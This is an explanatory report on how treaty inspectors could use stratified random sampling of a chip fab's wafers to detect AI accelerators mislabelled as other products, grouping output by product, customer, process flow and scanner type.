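# Dividing a Chip Fab's Output into Strata for Inspection Sampling

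## Why inspectors would divide a fab's output before sampling it

Stratified sampling means dividing a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Under an international AI treaty, inspectors could use it to check a small share of a chip factory's silicon wafers and still have a good chance of finding AI processors that the factory had made in secret. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have written proposals for one. Some of these would send inspectors into chip factories, but they give little detail on what the inspectors should do in a factory that produces tens of thousands of wafers.

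A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon measuring 300 millimetres across at advanced plants. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer in layers, and other machines add, etch and polish material between printings. The finished wafer carries a grid of rectangular dies, usually all of one design. A packaging plant cuts the wafer up and mounts the dies, each of which becomes a chip or part of one. Wafers move through the fab in batches called lots, commonly 25 wafers in one sealed box, that go through the same steps together.

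A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and its fab may be making chips for many customers at once. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. A technology node is a generation of manufacturing process, with a name such as "5-nanometre" that no longer refers to the size of any particular part of the transistor. An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the matrix multiplications needed to train and run AI models. Treaty proposals tend to count accelerators in units of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model whose die is so large that only about sixty fit on a wafer.

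### How a declared fab could hide accelerators

A government that wanted accelerators outside the treaty's reach would probably have to get them from a known fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert fabs cannot at present produce frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex to build unseen. The machinery is also hard to get, because one Dutch company, ASML, ships every extreme-ultraviolet lithography tool in the world, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

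Suppose such a fab gives inspectors a list of every wafer it has completed and what each one carries. Nearly all the entries are true, but a few hundred wafers listed as phone processors carry AI accelerators instead. The totals don't reveal this, because the wafer count is right and the consumption of silicon and electricity fits the declared volume. In this report, a mislabelled wafer is one that carries undeclared AI accelerators and that the fab has declared as some other product.

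The two kinds of chip share production lines. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes both a phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, and an AI accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910B, on 7-nanometre-class processes. False descriptions also have a partial precedent. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In that case the customer would have deceived the foundry, but treaty inspectors also have to allow for a fab that takes part in the deception with a state's backing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that violators may spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

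A small number of wafers could matter a good deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If half the dies on an H100 wafer worked, one wafer would yield about 30 working dies and 200 wafers about 6,000. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations of training, the level above which the treaty would ban new training runs. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 H100s would need about two days, ignoring losses from linking so many chips. A violator would still have to package the dies and find memory for them, and the treaty would put those steps under monitoring too.

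Sampling cannot find a wafer that the fab left off its list, so inspectors need another way to check that the list is complete. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on what it can produce. It can also be hard to decide what counts as one fab. SemiAnalysis notes that US export rules treat two of SMIC's buildings as separate, although they exchange wafers over an automated bridge and work as a single plant. A list that covered only one building would therefore be of little use.

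### What published proposals say about inspecting fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight treaty proposals and found fab inspections in only three: a survey by Wasil and colleagues, another by Scher and Thiergart, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They place the draft treaty among the other five because they class its provisions as production tracking. Under its Article VI, a technical body coordinates monitoring from the fabrication of logic and memory chips through testing, packaging and assembly, and any plant where tracking is not feasible must stop producing AI chips. The drafters leave the question of how to monitor a fab for later, writing that "the monitoring methods would also need to be described in an Annex".

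Proposals differ on what inspectors would look for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that, under an agreement requiring certain governance hardware in every accelerator, inspectors could check a sample of chips for that hardware, perhaps midway through production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two other possible aims, a ceiling on the number of chips and a rule that fabs make only authorised designs. The rule on designs is the closest to the mislabelling problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions independent teardown as a test, in which a laboratory takes a finished chip apart and infers its performance.

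Scher and colleagues think accelerators will be easy to recognize. They concede that phone chips are made with some of the same processes, but say an accelerator can be identified by its matrix-multiply circuits and its large high-bandwidth memory. This seems right for finished products but is less obviously so inside the fab, because high-bandwidth memory consists of separate stacks of chips that a packaging plant later mounts beside the processor. An inspector examining a wafer has only the circuits to go by. Scher and colleagues also consider a stricter treaty that bans new accelerators outright, and they point out that fabs would still need monitoring to confirm that they make only non-AI chips. Under such a ban, a fab making accelerators would have to pass the wafers off as another product or keep them out of its records.

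Even a good test needs inspectors to apply it, and there are few of them. Harack and colleagues, writing about data centres, say that millions of AI chips already exist and that fully checking them all at short intervals would be infeasible. They count random inspection among the practical uses of inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates on-site inspection, including at fabs, as currently deployable (2026), with labour as the constraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and argues that random audits at sites from fabs to data centres would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs a great many chips and so offers many chances to catch a diversion.

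That argument depends on a condition that Baker (2023) gives in a footnote to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*: random sampling tends to find violations quickly when the forbidden items are numerous and the permitted items are not vastly more numerous. A data centre full of illicit chips may well meet this condition, but a busy fab may not. If 200 wafers in an output of 50,000 were mislabelled, there would be 249 lawful wafers for every mislabelled one.

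A natural response is to inspect some places more closely than others, and two recent works lean toward this. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They recommend continuous remote monitoring as the main layer, with on-site inspections in response to anomalies, at a state's request, or as routine visits to top-tier facilities. This approach ranks facilities against each other but does not distinguish between parts of a single facility. Their best-known precedent is also of little help inside a fab. For thirteen years American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, but a missile has to be moved by truck, while one person can carry a box of 25 wafers.

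*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dividing output for inspection. It surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip between design and manufacture, and finds no single technique sufficient. It argues for tiers of assurance based on how critical the chip is, so that most of the effort goes to the products and workflows where a successful attack would do most harm. Such a tier could become a stratum with little change. But none of these works divides a fab's output into strata or states how many wafers inspectors should draw from any part of it.

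### Drawing wafers at random

The simplest plan is simple random sampling, in which inspectors draw n wafers from the N on the fab's list so that every possible set of n has the same chance of selection. A fixed rule such as "every fifth wafer" would be easier to run, but a fab that knew the rule could put its accelerators on wafers the inspectors would skip. For the same reason, the fab has to hand over its list before the draw.

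The detection probability is the chance that inspectors both draw at least one mislabelled wafer and recognise that it is mislabelled. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear material, calls the chance of drawing a false item the selection probability and the chance that the test then exposes it the identification probability. Suppose for now that the test never fails, so that only the draw matters.

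Let d be the number of mislabelled wafers and f = n/N the sampling fraction, the share of wafers that inspectors examine. The plan fails only if every one of the d wafers escapes the draw. The first escapes with probability (N − n)/N, which is 1 − f. Given that it has escaped, the n sampled wafers lie among the remaining N − 1, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way to the last mislabelled wafer gives the exact probability of failure as a product of d factors:

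(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

As long as d is small beside the number of unsampled wafers, every factor is close to 1 − f, and the product is close to (1 − f)^d. Hence:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^d

All the factors after the first are slightly smaller than 1 − f, so the approximation slightly understates the inspectors' chances.

An invented fab declares 50,000 wafers in a reporting period, has mislabelled 200 of them, and lets inspectors examine 281. The sampling fraction is 281/50,000, or 0.562 per cent, so each mislabelled wafer escapes inspection with probability 0.99438. All 200 escape with probability 0.99438^200, or about 0.324, which gives the inspectors about a 67.6 per cent chance of finding at least one. The exact product gives 67.7 per cent.

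Inspectors who look at fewer than six wafers in a thousand therefore catch this violation about two-thirds of the time. The result depends heavily on d, the number of mislabelled wafers. If the fab had mislabelled only 50 wafers, the same 281 inspections would have caught the violation about 25 per cent of the time, and with 20 wafers, 11 per cent. More inspections help, but with diminishing returns. With 200 mislabelled wafers, doubling the sample to 562 raises the chance of detection from 68 to about 90 per cent.

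An imperfect test lowers all these figures. If it recognises a mislabelled wafer with probability e, each such wafer escapes with probability 1 − ef, and the detection probability becomes roughly 1 − (1 − ef)^d. With e at one half, the 68 per cent falls to 43. The probability is lower still if the test tends to fail on all the wafers together. If the fab has applied the same disguise to the whole hidden batch, the test works either on all of those wafers or on none. When those two outcomes are equally likely, the detection probability is half of 68 per cent, or 34.

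### What makes a group a stratum

The sample of 281 was drawn from the whole list, including wafers that may have had no chance of carrying accelerators. Suppose inspectors had good reason to think only 10,000 of the 50,000 wafers could carry them. If they drew all 281 from those 10,000, the sampling fraction would rise to 2.81 per cent and the chance of catching at least one of 200 mislabelled wafers would rise to 99.7 per cent. This gain requires no extra inspections, only knowledge about the wafers before the draw.

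A second reason to divide the output is that a simple random sample may include few or no wafers from a small group. If one product accounts for 500 of the 50,000 wafers, a sample of 281 contains about three of them on average and has about a 6 per cent chance of containing none. Inspectors who particularly distrust that product would want to choose how many of its wafers to sample.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has divided nuclear inventories into strata for decades, and its definition is a good model. The IAEA defines a stratum as a group of items or batches that have similar physical and chemical characteristics, such as uranium enrichment or container size, and whose declared values are based on the same accounting method. Fresh and spent reactor fuel, for example, are separate strata. Because the items in a stratum have similar contents, a few can represent the rest,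 and because they are accounted for and measured in the same way, inspectors can use one test with one known error for the whole group. The equivalent in a fab is a set of wafers with similar contents that inspectors can check by the same procedure against the same reference design.

The analogy needs one adjustment. A nuclear violator typically removes material, so the inspector looks for a container that holds less than the records show. A fab that mislabels wafers has the right number of them, but with the wrong circuits. Wafers with similar declared contents may therefore differ greatly in what they could be hiding. For finding accelerators, similarity in what wafers could hide matters more than similarity in what the fab declares.

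A stratum would normally contain hundreds of production lots, which are units of manufacture. It also differs from a cluster. Cluster sampling picks some groups at random and ignores the others, whereas a stratified plan ordinarily draws from every group. Inspectors can easily miss mislabelled wafers concentrated in a few lots if they open only a few boxes and examine everything inside, though this would be convenient. In the invented fab, 50,000 wafers make 2,000 lots of 25, and the 200 mislabelled wafers would most naturally fill eight of those lots. Inspectors who examined all 275 wafers in 11 randomly chosen lots would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding any mislabelled wafers. If they took one wafer from each of 281 randomly chosen lots, the chance would be about 70 per cent.

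Inspectors need to fix the strata before they draw the sample, because groups formed after seeing the results are not strata in this sense. Survey statisticians sort finished samples into groups, which they call post-stratification, and this can make an estimate more precise. But it cannot add wafers to a group that the draw happened to miss, and in a compliance dispute it would invite the accusation that one side had chosen the groups to suit its case.

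Inspectors must then decide how to define the strata and how many wafers to sample from each. They could use the fab's records to divide wafers by the product or customer on the label, the route through the plant, or the scanners able to print them. The two decisions affect each other because a violator can respond to both. Suppose all 281 inspections go to the 10,000 suspect wafers. If the fab can move a wafer out of that stratum by changing its label, it will move the 200 accelerator wafers in with the other 40,000, where the chance of detection is zero.

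## Dividing by product and customer

A fab's order book already lists its wafers by product and by customer, so inspectors could divide the output either way with little extra work. Both divisions are appealing because accelerators differ from car chips and some buyers deserve more suspicion than others. But the fab or its customer writes the entries, and either may be the violator. The value of each division therefore depends on how well inspectors can check the entries against the wafers themselves.

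### What distinguishes one product from another

The easiest thing to see on a finished wafer is the size of its dies. A lithography machine prints one rectangle at a time, normally no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, nearly reaches it. The main processor in an expensive phone covers only about 100 square millimetres, so an inspector could tell a wafer of phone processors from a wafer of H100s with a ruler. Because its dies are smaller, the phone wafer carries around 600 of them, about ten times as many as the H100 wafer.

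The circuits inside the die are a better guide, although metal wiring covers them on a finished wafer, so inspectors can't see them at a glance. The full H100 design repeats a single processing unit 144 times, and each copy contains circuits for multiplying matrices. A phone processor combines a few general-purpose cores, a graphics section, circuits for the camera and often a radio modem. Most phone processors also include a small matrix-multiply unit for running AI on the phone, so finding one proves little, and inspectors would have to check how much of the die such units occupy.

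Memory connections also help identify accelerators, which usually have wide interfaces along their edges for high-bandwidth memory. Chips for phones, servers and games machines use other kinds of memory that need different interface circuits. US export rules already take memory bandwidth into account. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a processing-performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both figures describe a finished device, but an inspector could estimate them from the number of matrix units on a die and the width of its memory interface.

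Packaging gives the clearest evidence of a chip's intended use, but it happens too late to help an inspector inside the fab. TSMC uses CoWoS to mount data-centre processors and their high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. For phones, it offers InFO-PoP, which combines the processor with ordinary memory in one compact package.

| Product family | Usual die size (mm²) | Main contents | Memory connections | Likeness to an accelerator |
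|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Up to about 800, or several smaller dies | Many identical matrix-multiply units | Usually high-bandwidth memory | – |
| Consumer graphics processor | 150 to 750 | Many identical units, plus graphics circuits | Graphics memory | Very close |
| Driver-assistance processor | 250 to 450 or more | Phone-like mixture with larger matrix units | Low-power memory | Fairly close |
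| Network switch chip | Several hundred | Packet handling and buffers, ringed by fast data links | Mostly on the die | Similar size, different contents |
| Server processor | 70 to 600 | Tens of large cores and their caches | Server memory | Moderate |
| Phone processor | About 100 | Patchwork of different blocks | Low-power memory | Slight |
| Car microcontroller | Usually under 50 | Small core, flash memory, analogue circuits | On the die | None |

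Consumer graphics processors are the hardest chips to separate from accelerators. Nvidia builds both from related designs, and people train AI models on graphics cards, so the boundary depends partly on how a treaty defines an accelerator. Microcontrollers, power-management chips and image sensors are easy to tell from accelerators on close inspection.

Die size and a high-bandwidth memory interface, the two easiest marks, are less reliable for identifying newer accelerators. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each, mounted on other dies that hold the connections to high-bandwidth memory. A wafer of these compute dies would have dies the size of a phone processor and no high-bandwidth memory interface, though the repeated matrix units would still identify it. Designers also now have more room to split a processor into small dies, because TSMC has made packages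 with a base 3.5 times the reticle limit since 2024 and is preparing larger ones.

### Grouping thousands of products into families

In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products with 305 process technologies for 534 customers, according to its annual report. TSMC's figures for 2024 were 11,878 products, 288 technologies and 522 customers. These figures cover the whole company, whose fabs had a combined capacity of more than 17 million 300-millimetre-equivalent wafers in 2025. A single fab would make fewer products, but probably still too many for inspectors to treat each one as a stratum.

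Suppose the invented fab's 50,000 wafers cover 300 products. Twenty best-sellers account for 40,000 wafers, an average of 2,000 each, and the other 280 products share the remaining 10,000, or about 36 each. One inspection per product would take 300 inspections, more than the 281 available, and 280 of them would go to the small products. If the fab hid 200 accelerator wafers among the 2,000 of one best-seller, the single inspection of that product would have a 10 per cent chance of hitting a hidden wafer, compared with 68 per cent for the simple random sample.

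A list of individual products also goes out of date. TSMC's product count rose by 804 in a year, after subtracting products that customers stopped ordering. Inspectors who must fix their strata before the draw need categories that will also fit new products, such as the next phone processor.

TSMC sorts its sales into "platforms", but these are too coarse for this purpose. High-performance computing brought in 58 per cent of revenue in 2025, smartphones 29, and cars and the Internet of Things 5 each. TSMC (2026) put high-performance computing at 66 per cent and smartphones at 22 for the second quarter of 2026. *台積電財報* (黃, 2026), an article on the company's results, gives 68 and 21 per cent for the third quarter, with 4 per cent each for cars and the Internet of Things. The high-performance computing platform contains AI accelerators but also PC and server processors, consumer graphics processors,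 network chips and programmable chips, so a fab could declare accelerators as graphics processors without moving them to another platform. Inspectors also cannot tell from the percentages how many wafers each platform uses, because they measure revenue and a wafer of accelerators sells for far more than a wafer of microcontrollers.

Inspectors would do better to group products by the test each one needs. For wafers declared as microcontrollers or phone processors, measuring the dies and quickly checking the layout would expose most substitutions. Wafers declared as graphics processors would need a detailed comparison with the declared design. These groups fall slightly short of ideal strata because each product in a group has its own reference design, even though the test procedure is the same. Grouping this way still lets inspectors reserve their slowest tests for the wafers that need them.

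Product families are a weaker guide to where hidden wafers are, because the violator chooses the label. If a violator labels 200 accelerator wafers as phone wafers, and the test detects such wafers 95 per cent of the time, the 281 inspections have about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the violator labels them as graphics wafers instead, and the test detects them only half the time, the chance falls to 43 per cent. A careful violator would choose the family that most resembles accelerators, provided the fab makes enough of it to hide the wafers.

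### What a foundry knows about a customer

A chip designer sends the foundry a file of geometric shapes for every layer of the chip. The foundry or a specialist supplier turns this file into masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer. The foundry therefore holds the complete layout of everything it manufactures, along with the name on the contract, the number of wafers ordered and the delivery address. It knows much less about what the chip will do and who will eventually use it. A layout contains billions of shapes, and a foundry can check that it is manufacturable without working out the chip's purpose.

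The customer named on the contract may be a middleman. TSMC's annual report lists eight "value chain aggregators", firms that manage design and production for other chip companies, among the company's partners. Foundries also long relied on customers to tell them what a chip was for. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that foundries had great difficulty detecting customers who misdescribed a chip's performance.

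### The Sophgo orders

US export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, found that TSMC had made the main compute die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. During 2023 and 2024 TSMC had supplied such dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which sells machines for mining cryptocurrency. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

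Estimates of the quantity have grown. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article from the month of the discovery, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) blamed TSMC's weak checks on end customers and wrote of thousands of wafers. CSIS's later figure of more than 2 million chips implies many more. Even at a hundred dies per wafer, a high estimate for dies of this kind, 2 million chips would have taken 20,000 wafers.

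In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply US technology to firms on the list. US officials also investigated TSMC, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Inspectors who compared the Sophgo wafers with the design on file would have found that they matched, because TSMC had made exactly what Sophgo sent. The account of what the design was for and where the dies would go was false. To catch this, inspectors would have had to examine the design itself and recognise it as an accelerator. With that kind of test, they would not have needed to suspect Sophgo. If TSMC made 17 million wafers in each of the two years and 20,000 of the total carried these dies, a random draw of 2,000 wafers a year would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one.

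The customer column in TSMC's records may have been accurate throughout, since Sophgo did place the orders. But inspectors want to know where the chips will end up, and a customer's name is only a claim about where they are meant to go.

### The US foundry due diligence rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. As CSIS explains, it covers logic chips made on 16- or 14-nanometre processes or more advanced ones, including chips with no connection to AI. To export one without a licence, a foundry needed an attestation of the chip's performance from a designer or packaging company that BIS had approved or authorised. Designers headquartered in China could not qualify. The rule also lowered the transistor count at which a chip is controlled from 50 billion to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the export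 date and whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a leading phone processor of the same period had about 20 billion. Foundries had to fill in vetting forms on their customers and report to BIS.

The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce another Biden-era chip regulation to which the foundry rule referred, and the journalist Alexandra Alper reported in August 2026 that this had left enforcement of the foundry rule uncertain. In a July letter to BIS, posted on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that a loophole in the rule was still open. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, asked BIS to make clear that the rule remained in effect, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

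BIS issued stricter rules on 16 November 2026, and they took effect three days later. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers get US licences, and that this leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026) reports that foundries may no longer rely on a customer's specifications for a design's performance. BIS also removed an exemption that foundries had used for chips designed for non-AI purposes such as phones, according to Faisal's *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

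In less than two years, US regulators went from asking approved companies to vouch for their chips to giving very little weight to a customer's own description. Treaty inspectors cannot assume the fab is honest, so they would have at least as much reason to doubt such descriptions.

### The case for watching some customers more closely

Customer strata would let inspectors take a larger share of wafers from buyers they distrust, such as new companies or those with obscure owners. The argument for doing this has three premises:

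- Hidden accelerators are more likely to be among the wafers of some customers than of others.
- Inspectors can pick out those customers before the draw.
- The violator cannot easily put the hidden wafers under another customer's name.

If all of these hold, inspectors gain in the same way as when they could narrow the search from 50,000 wafers to 10,000.

There is decent support for the idea that risk varies between customers. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms evade foundry checks through shell companies. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, proposes random inspections of exported AI chips. It calculates that 229 inspections in a stock of 1 million chips would give 90 per cent confidence of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing. That figure applies if all chips are equally risky, and the paper suggests improving on it by inspecting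 risky purchasers more often and trusted firms less.

Picking out the risky customers is harder. Sophgo belonged to a known business group, and Patel and colleagues write that Huawei also obtained wafers through many other established Chinese design firms. A rule aimed at new customers might have missed most of these firms. When discussing purchases of chipmaking equipment, Patel and colleagues also note that Huawei's network can create shell companies faster than regulators can update their lists. A government could set up a design firm years in advance and have it order ordinary chips until it no longer looked new.

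The weakest assumption is that wafers will stay under one name, because a state-directed fab assigns the names itself. It can invent a customer or add the hidden wafers to a real customer's orders. A large customer's orders would hide them best. TSMC's biggest customer accounted for 19 per cent of its revenue in 2025. A customer with 19 per cent of the invented fab's wafers would have 9,500, and adding 200 would increase its order by only about 2 per cent, which is unlikely to attract attention. Using a foreign company's name carries some risk, since that company could tell inspectors how many wafers it received. A domestic company under pressure from the same government would probably confirm whatever number the fab had entered.

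Customer strata are therefore much better at catching a buyer who deceives an honest foundry than a fab that takes part in the violation. A treaty body might still want them, because both kinds of violation are possible and new or opaque customers may deserve some extra inspections, as long as well-known customers still get a fair share.

### Keeping customers' names secret

Foundries would resist handing over their customer lists in any case. The size and timing of an order can reveal when a company plans to launch a product and how many units it expects to sell. The inspectors may include nationals of countries where that company's rivals are based. TSMC lets only authorised staff see each customer's engineering and production data, and in its annual report it identifies its two largest customers only as "Customer A" and "Customer B".

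A treaty could extend that practice to every customer. The fab would give each customer a permanent code and use that code on its wafer list. Inspectors would also receive a few facts about each customer, such as the year of the first order and the country of registration. They could then form strata and notice a sudden jump in one customer's orders without learning who the customer was.

The treaty could require a cryptographic commitment to stop the fab from later changing which customer a code stands for. The fab would join the customer's name to a long random number and put the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It would give the inspectors the fingerprint before the draw. If a wafer later failed its test, the fab would have to reveal the name and the random number, and the inspectors would recompute the fingerprint to check that it matched.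 The random number is necessary because a large foundry has only a few hundred customers. Without it, an inspector could run the name of every chip company through the hash function and see which fingerprints matched.

Codes would still reveal something about who the customers are, because order size can identify a large buyer. Analysts generally take TSMC's two largest customers to be Nvidia and Apple because few other companies buy so much. The facts attached to each code would also come from the fab, so an independent auditor with access to the names would need to check them. Even then, a commitment only shows that the fab has not changed the name since the draw. If a domestic phone company let the fab record hidden wafers under its name, those wafers would carry a genuine code with a long and respectable order history.

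## Dividing by process flow and tool set

A fab can record any customer's name for a wafer, but it needs particular steps and machines to make 5-nanometre transistors. Inspectors could therefore also divide the output by process flow or by tool set. A process flow, or route, is the ordered list of manufacturing steps a wafer passes through. A tool set is the group of machines able to run a given flow, the most important of which are the scanners (modern lithography machines). Inspectors can check parts of both for themselves, although neither separates accelerators from every other product.

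### A lot's route through the fab

When a fab starts a lot, the software that directs production, called the manufacturing execution system, assigns it a number and a route. An advanced route has many hundreds of steps and takes about three months. For each step, the system stores the type of machine to use and the recipe, the list of settings for that machine. When a suitable machine becomes free, an overhead carrier brings it the next box of wafers.

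Most of the route repeats one cycle with different patterns. A machine coats the wafers with resist, a light-sensitive film. A scanner loads the mask for that layer and projects its pattern onto the film. The fab develops the film and measures how well the new pattern lines up with the layers below. If the alignment is poor, the fab can strip the film and print the layer again, a process called rework. Once the alignment is acceptable, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or use it to add material, and the next cycle begins. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024) lists 40 to 80 patterning cycles.

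Nearly everything specific to one chip design is in its masks, so two designs that share a process flow go through the same kinds of machines with almost the same recipes.

At each step the execution system records the lot number, machine, recipe, time and number of wafers. At a scanner it also records the mask in use. The scanners, measuring instruments, carriers and mask store keep their own logs. Fabs already need all these records so that their engineers can trace a fault in a chip to a particular machine and day.

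How much a violator has to falsify depends on the label it chooses. Suppose the hypothetical fab hides 200 accelerator wafers, or eight lots, among phone processors that use the same 80-mask flow. It would have to replace an accelerator mask's ID with a phone mask's ID in 640 entries, 80 per lot, and make the scanner logs and the mask store match the changed entries. It could leave the other records of those lots unchanged. If it declared the eight lots as car chips from an older node, it would have to invent an entire route with plausible measurements and explain scanner time that no declared wafer had used.

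A state-backed fab could do either, since it runs the software. Inspectors could make this harder by copying the logs every day, long before anyone knows which wafers they will draw. They could also check the plant itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how nuclear inspectors verify a facility's layout and keep the facility under surveillance, as well as measuring the declared material. In a fab, the equivalent might be an agreed map of all the scanners, with a camera at each one to count the boxes that enter.

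### What separates one node from another

The node's name would be the simplest label for a flow, but the manufacturer chooses it. Patel and colleagues recount how CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, benefited from this. The US export controls of 2022 covered its advanced process, which had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. In 2023 the rules adopted a new way of calculating half-pitch, which put CXMT's process just outside the controls. The company also changed the node's name from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19, though the process stayed the same throughout. A treaty would therefore need to define nodes by physical features and fix how they are measured.

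Contacted gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, is a good candidate. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* describes nodes by this figure and the height of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic circuits. For TSMC's 7-nanometre node, N7, the gate pitch is 57 nanometres and the cell height is 240 nanometres. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that gate pitch is 6 nanometres smaller at N3 than at N5. Inspectors could also measure the finest metal pitch, the spacing of the closest wires.

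| TSMC node | Transistor type | Gate pitch (nm) | Finest metal pitch (nm) | Layers printed with extreme-ultraviolet light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N28 | Planar | About 117 | About 90 | None |
| N7 | FinFET | 57 | 40 | None |
| N5 | FinFET | 51 | 28 | Up to 14 |
| N3 | FinFET | 45 | 23 | Up to 25 |

From N7 to N3 the number in the name falls by more than half, but gate pitch falls by only about a fifth. An electron microscope can still measure the change in pitch if the fab lets inspectors cut a piece from the wafer. The type of transistor is even easier to recognise. In a planar transistor the current runs through a flat channel, in a FinFET the channel stands up like a fin, and in the gate-all-around transistors of the 2-nanometre generation the gate surrounds the channel.

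Memory cell size is of little use for telling N3E, a cheaper version of N3, from N5. Every advanced chip contains millions of identical memory cells, which would make them convenient to measure, but James notes that they are no smaller in N3E than in N5. Counting the fins in a transistor would not help much either, because N3E lets designers mix cells with different fin configurations, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*.

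The number of layers printed with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light separates the newest nodes well. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives up to 14 for N5. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives up to 25 for N3, some of which need more than one exposure. But inspectors cannot simply count these layers on a finished wafer. They would have to get the number from the mask set and scanner logs, so they would still depend on the fab's own records.

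Inspectors could group variants of a process into one stratum rather than give every named process its own. For example, N5P and N4 follow the design rules of N5, and N3P and N3X are closely related to N3E. This would reduce TSMC's 305 process technologies to a much shorter list of families.

The boundary between advanced and mature nodes is harder to set. ASML used to count all logic chips at 28 nanometres and below as advanced, but in 2024 it moved the line to 7 nanometres. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024) gives ASML's estimates for 2025 as 2.0 million advanced logic wafers a month under the old definition and 0.7 million under the new one. The 1.3 million wafers a month that make up the difference come from nodes that can still make accelerators, though less capable ones. Nvidia's V100, for example, the processor on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, came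 from a 12-nanometre process.

### Three groups of scanners

The finest pattern a scanner can print in a single exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light and the design of its optics. EUV scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The roadmap in *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists a half-pitch of 13 nanometres (a pitch of 26) for the standard type and 8 nanometres for the newer High-NA type, which gathers light from a wider range of angles.

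Immersion scanners project 193-nanometre light through a thin film of water. One exposure can print a pitch of about 76 nanometres, which is too coarse for the wiring of N7. To reach a pitch of 40 nanometres, a fab can print lines 80 nanometres apart, coat their sides with a thin film, and then remove the original lines. The remaining coatings stand 40 nanometres apart. A fab can repeat this process, a form of multiple patterning, to halve the pitch again, but doing so adds steps and more chances for error.

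Older scanners work without water, at wavelengths of 193, 248 or 365 nanometres. They print the large features of mature chips and the coarse upper layers of advanced ones.

Inspectors would do better to classify each wafer by the most advanced group of scanners that its flow requires than by the individual scanners it passed through. No fab makes a chip with EUV alone. If a wafer goes through 70 patterning cycles and 20 of them use EUV, immersion and older scanners print the other 50. The same scanner may also pattern phone processors in the morning and car chips in the afternoon, so all the wafers that passed through one particular immersion scanner would make a poor stratum.

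### How scanners limit leading-edge output

Every EUV layer takes at least one exposure on an EUV scanner, so the number of scanners limits how many leading-edge wafers a fab can make:

leading-edge wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this kind of calculation to estimate world output. At 160 wafers an hour, 84 per cent uptime and 20 EUV exposures per wafer, one scanner can support about 60,000 wafers a year, or 4,900 a month. The resulting world total of about 2 million wafers a year was close to a separate estimate based on rumoured production at TSMC and Samsung.

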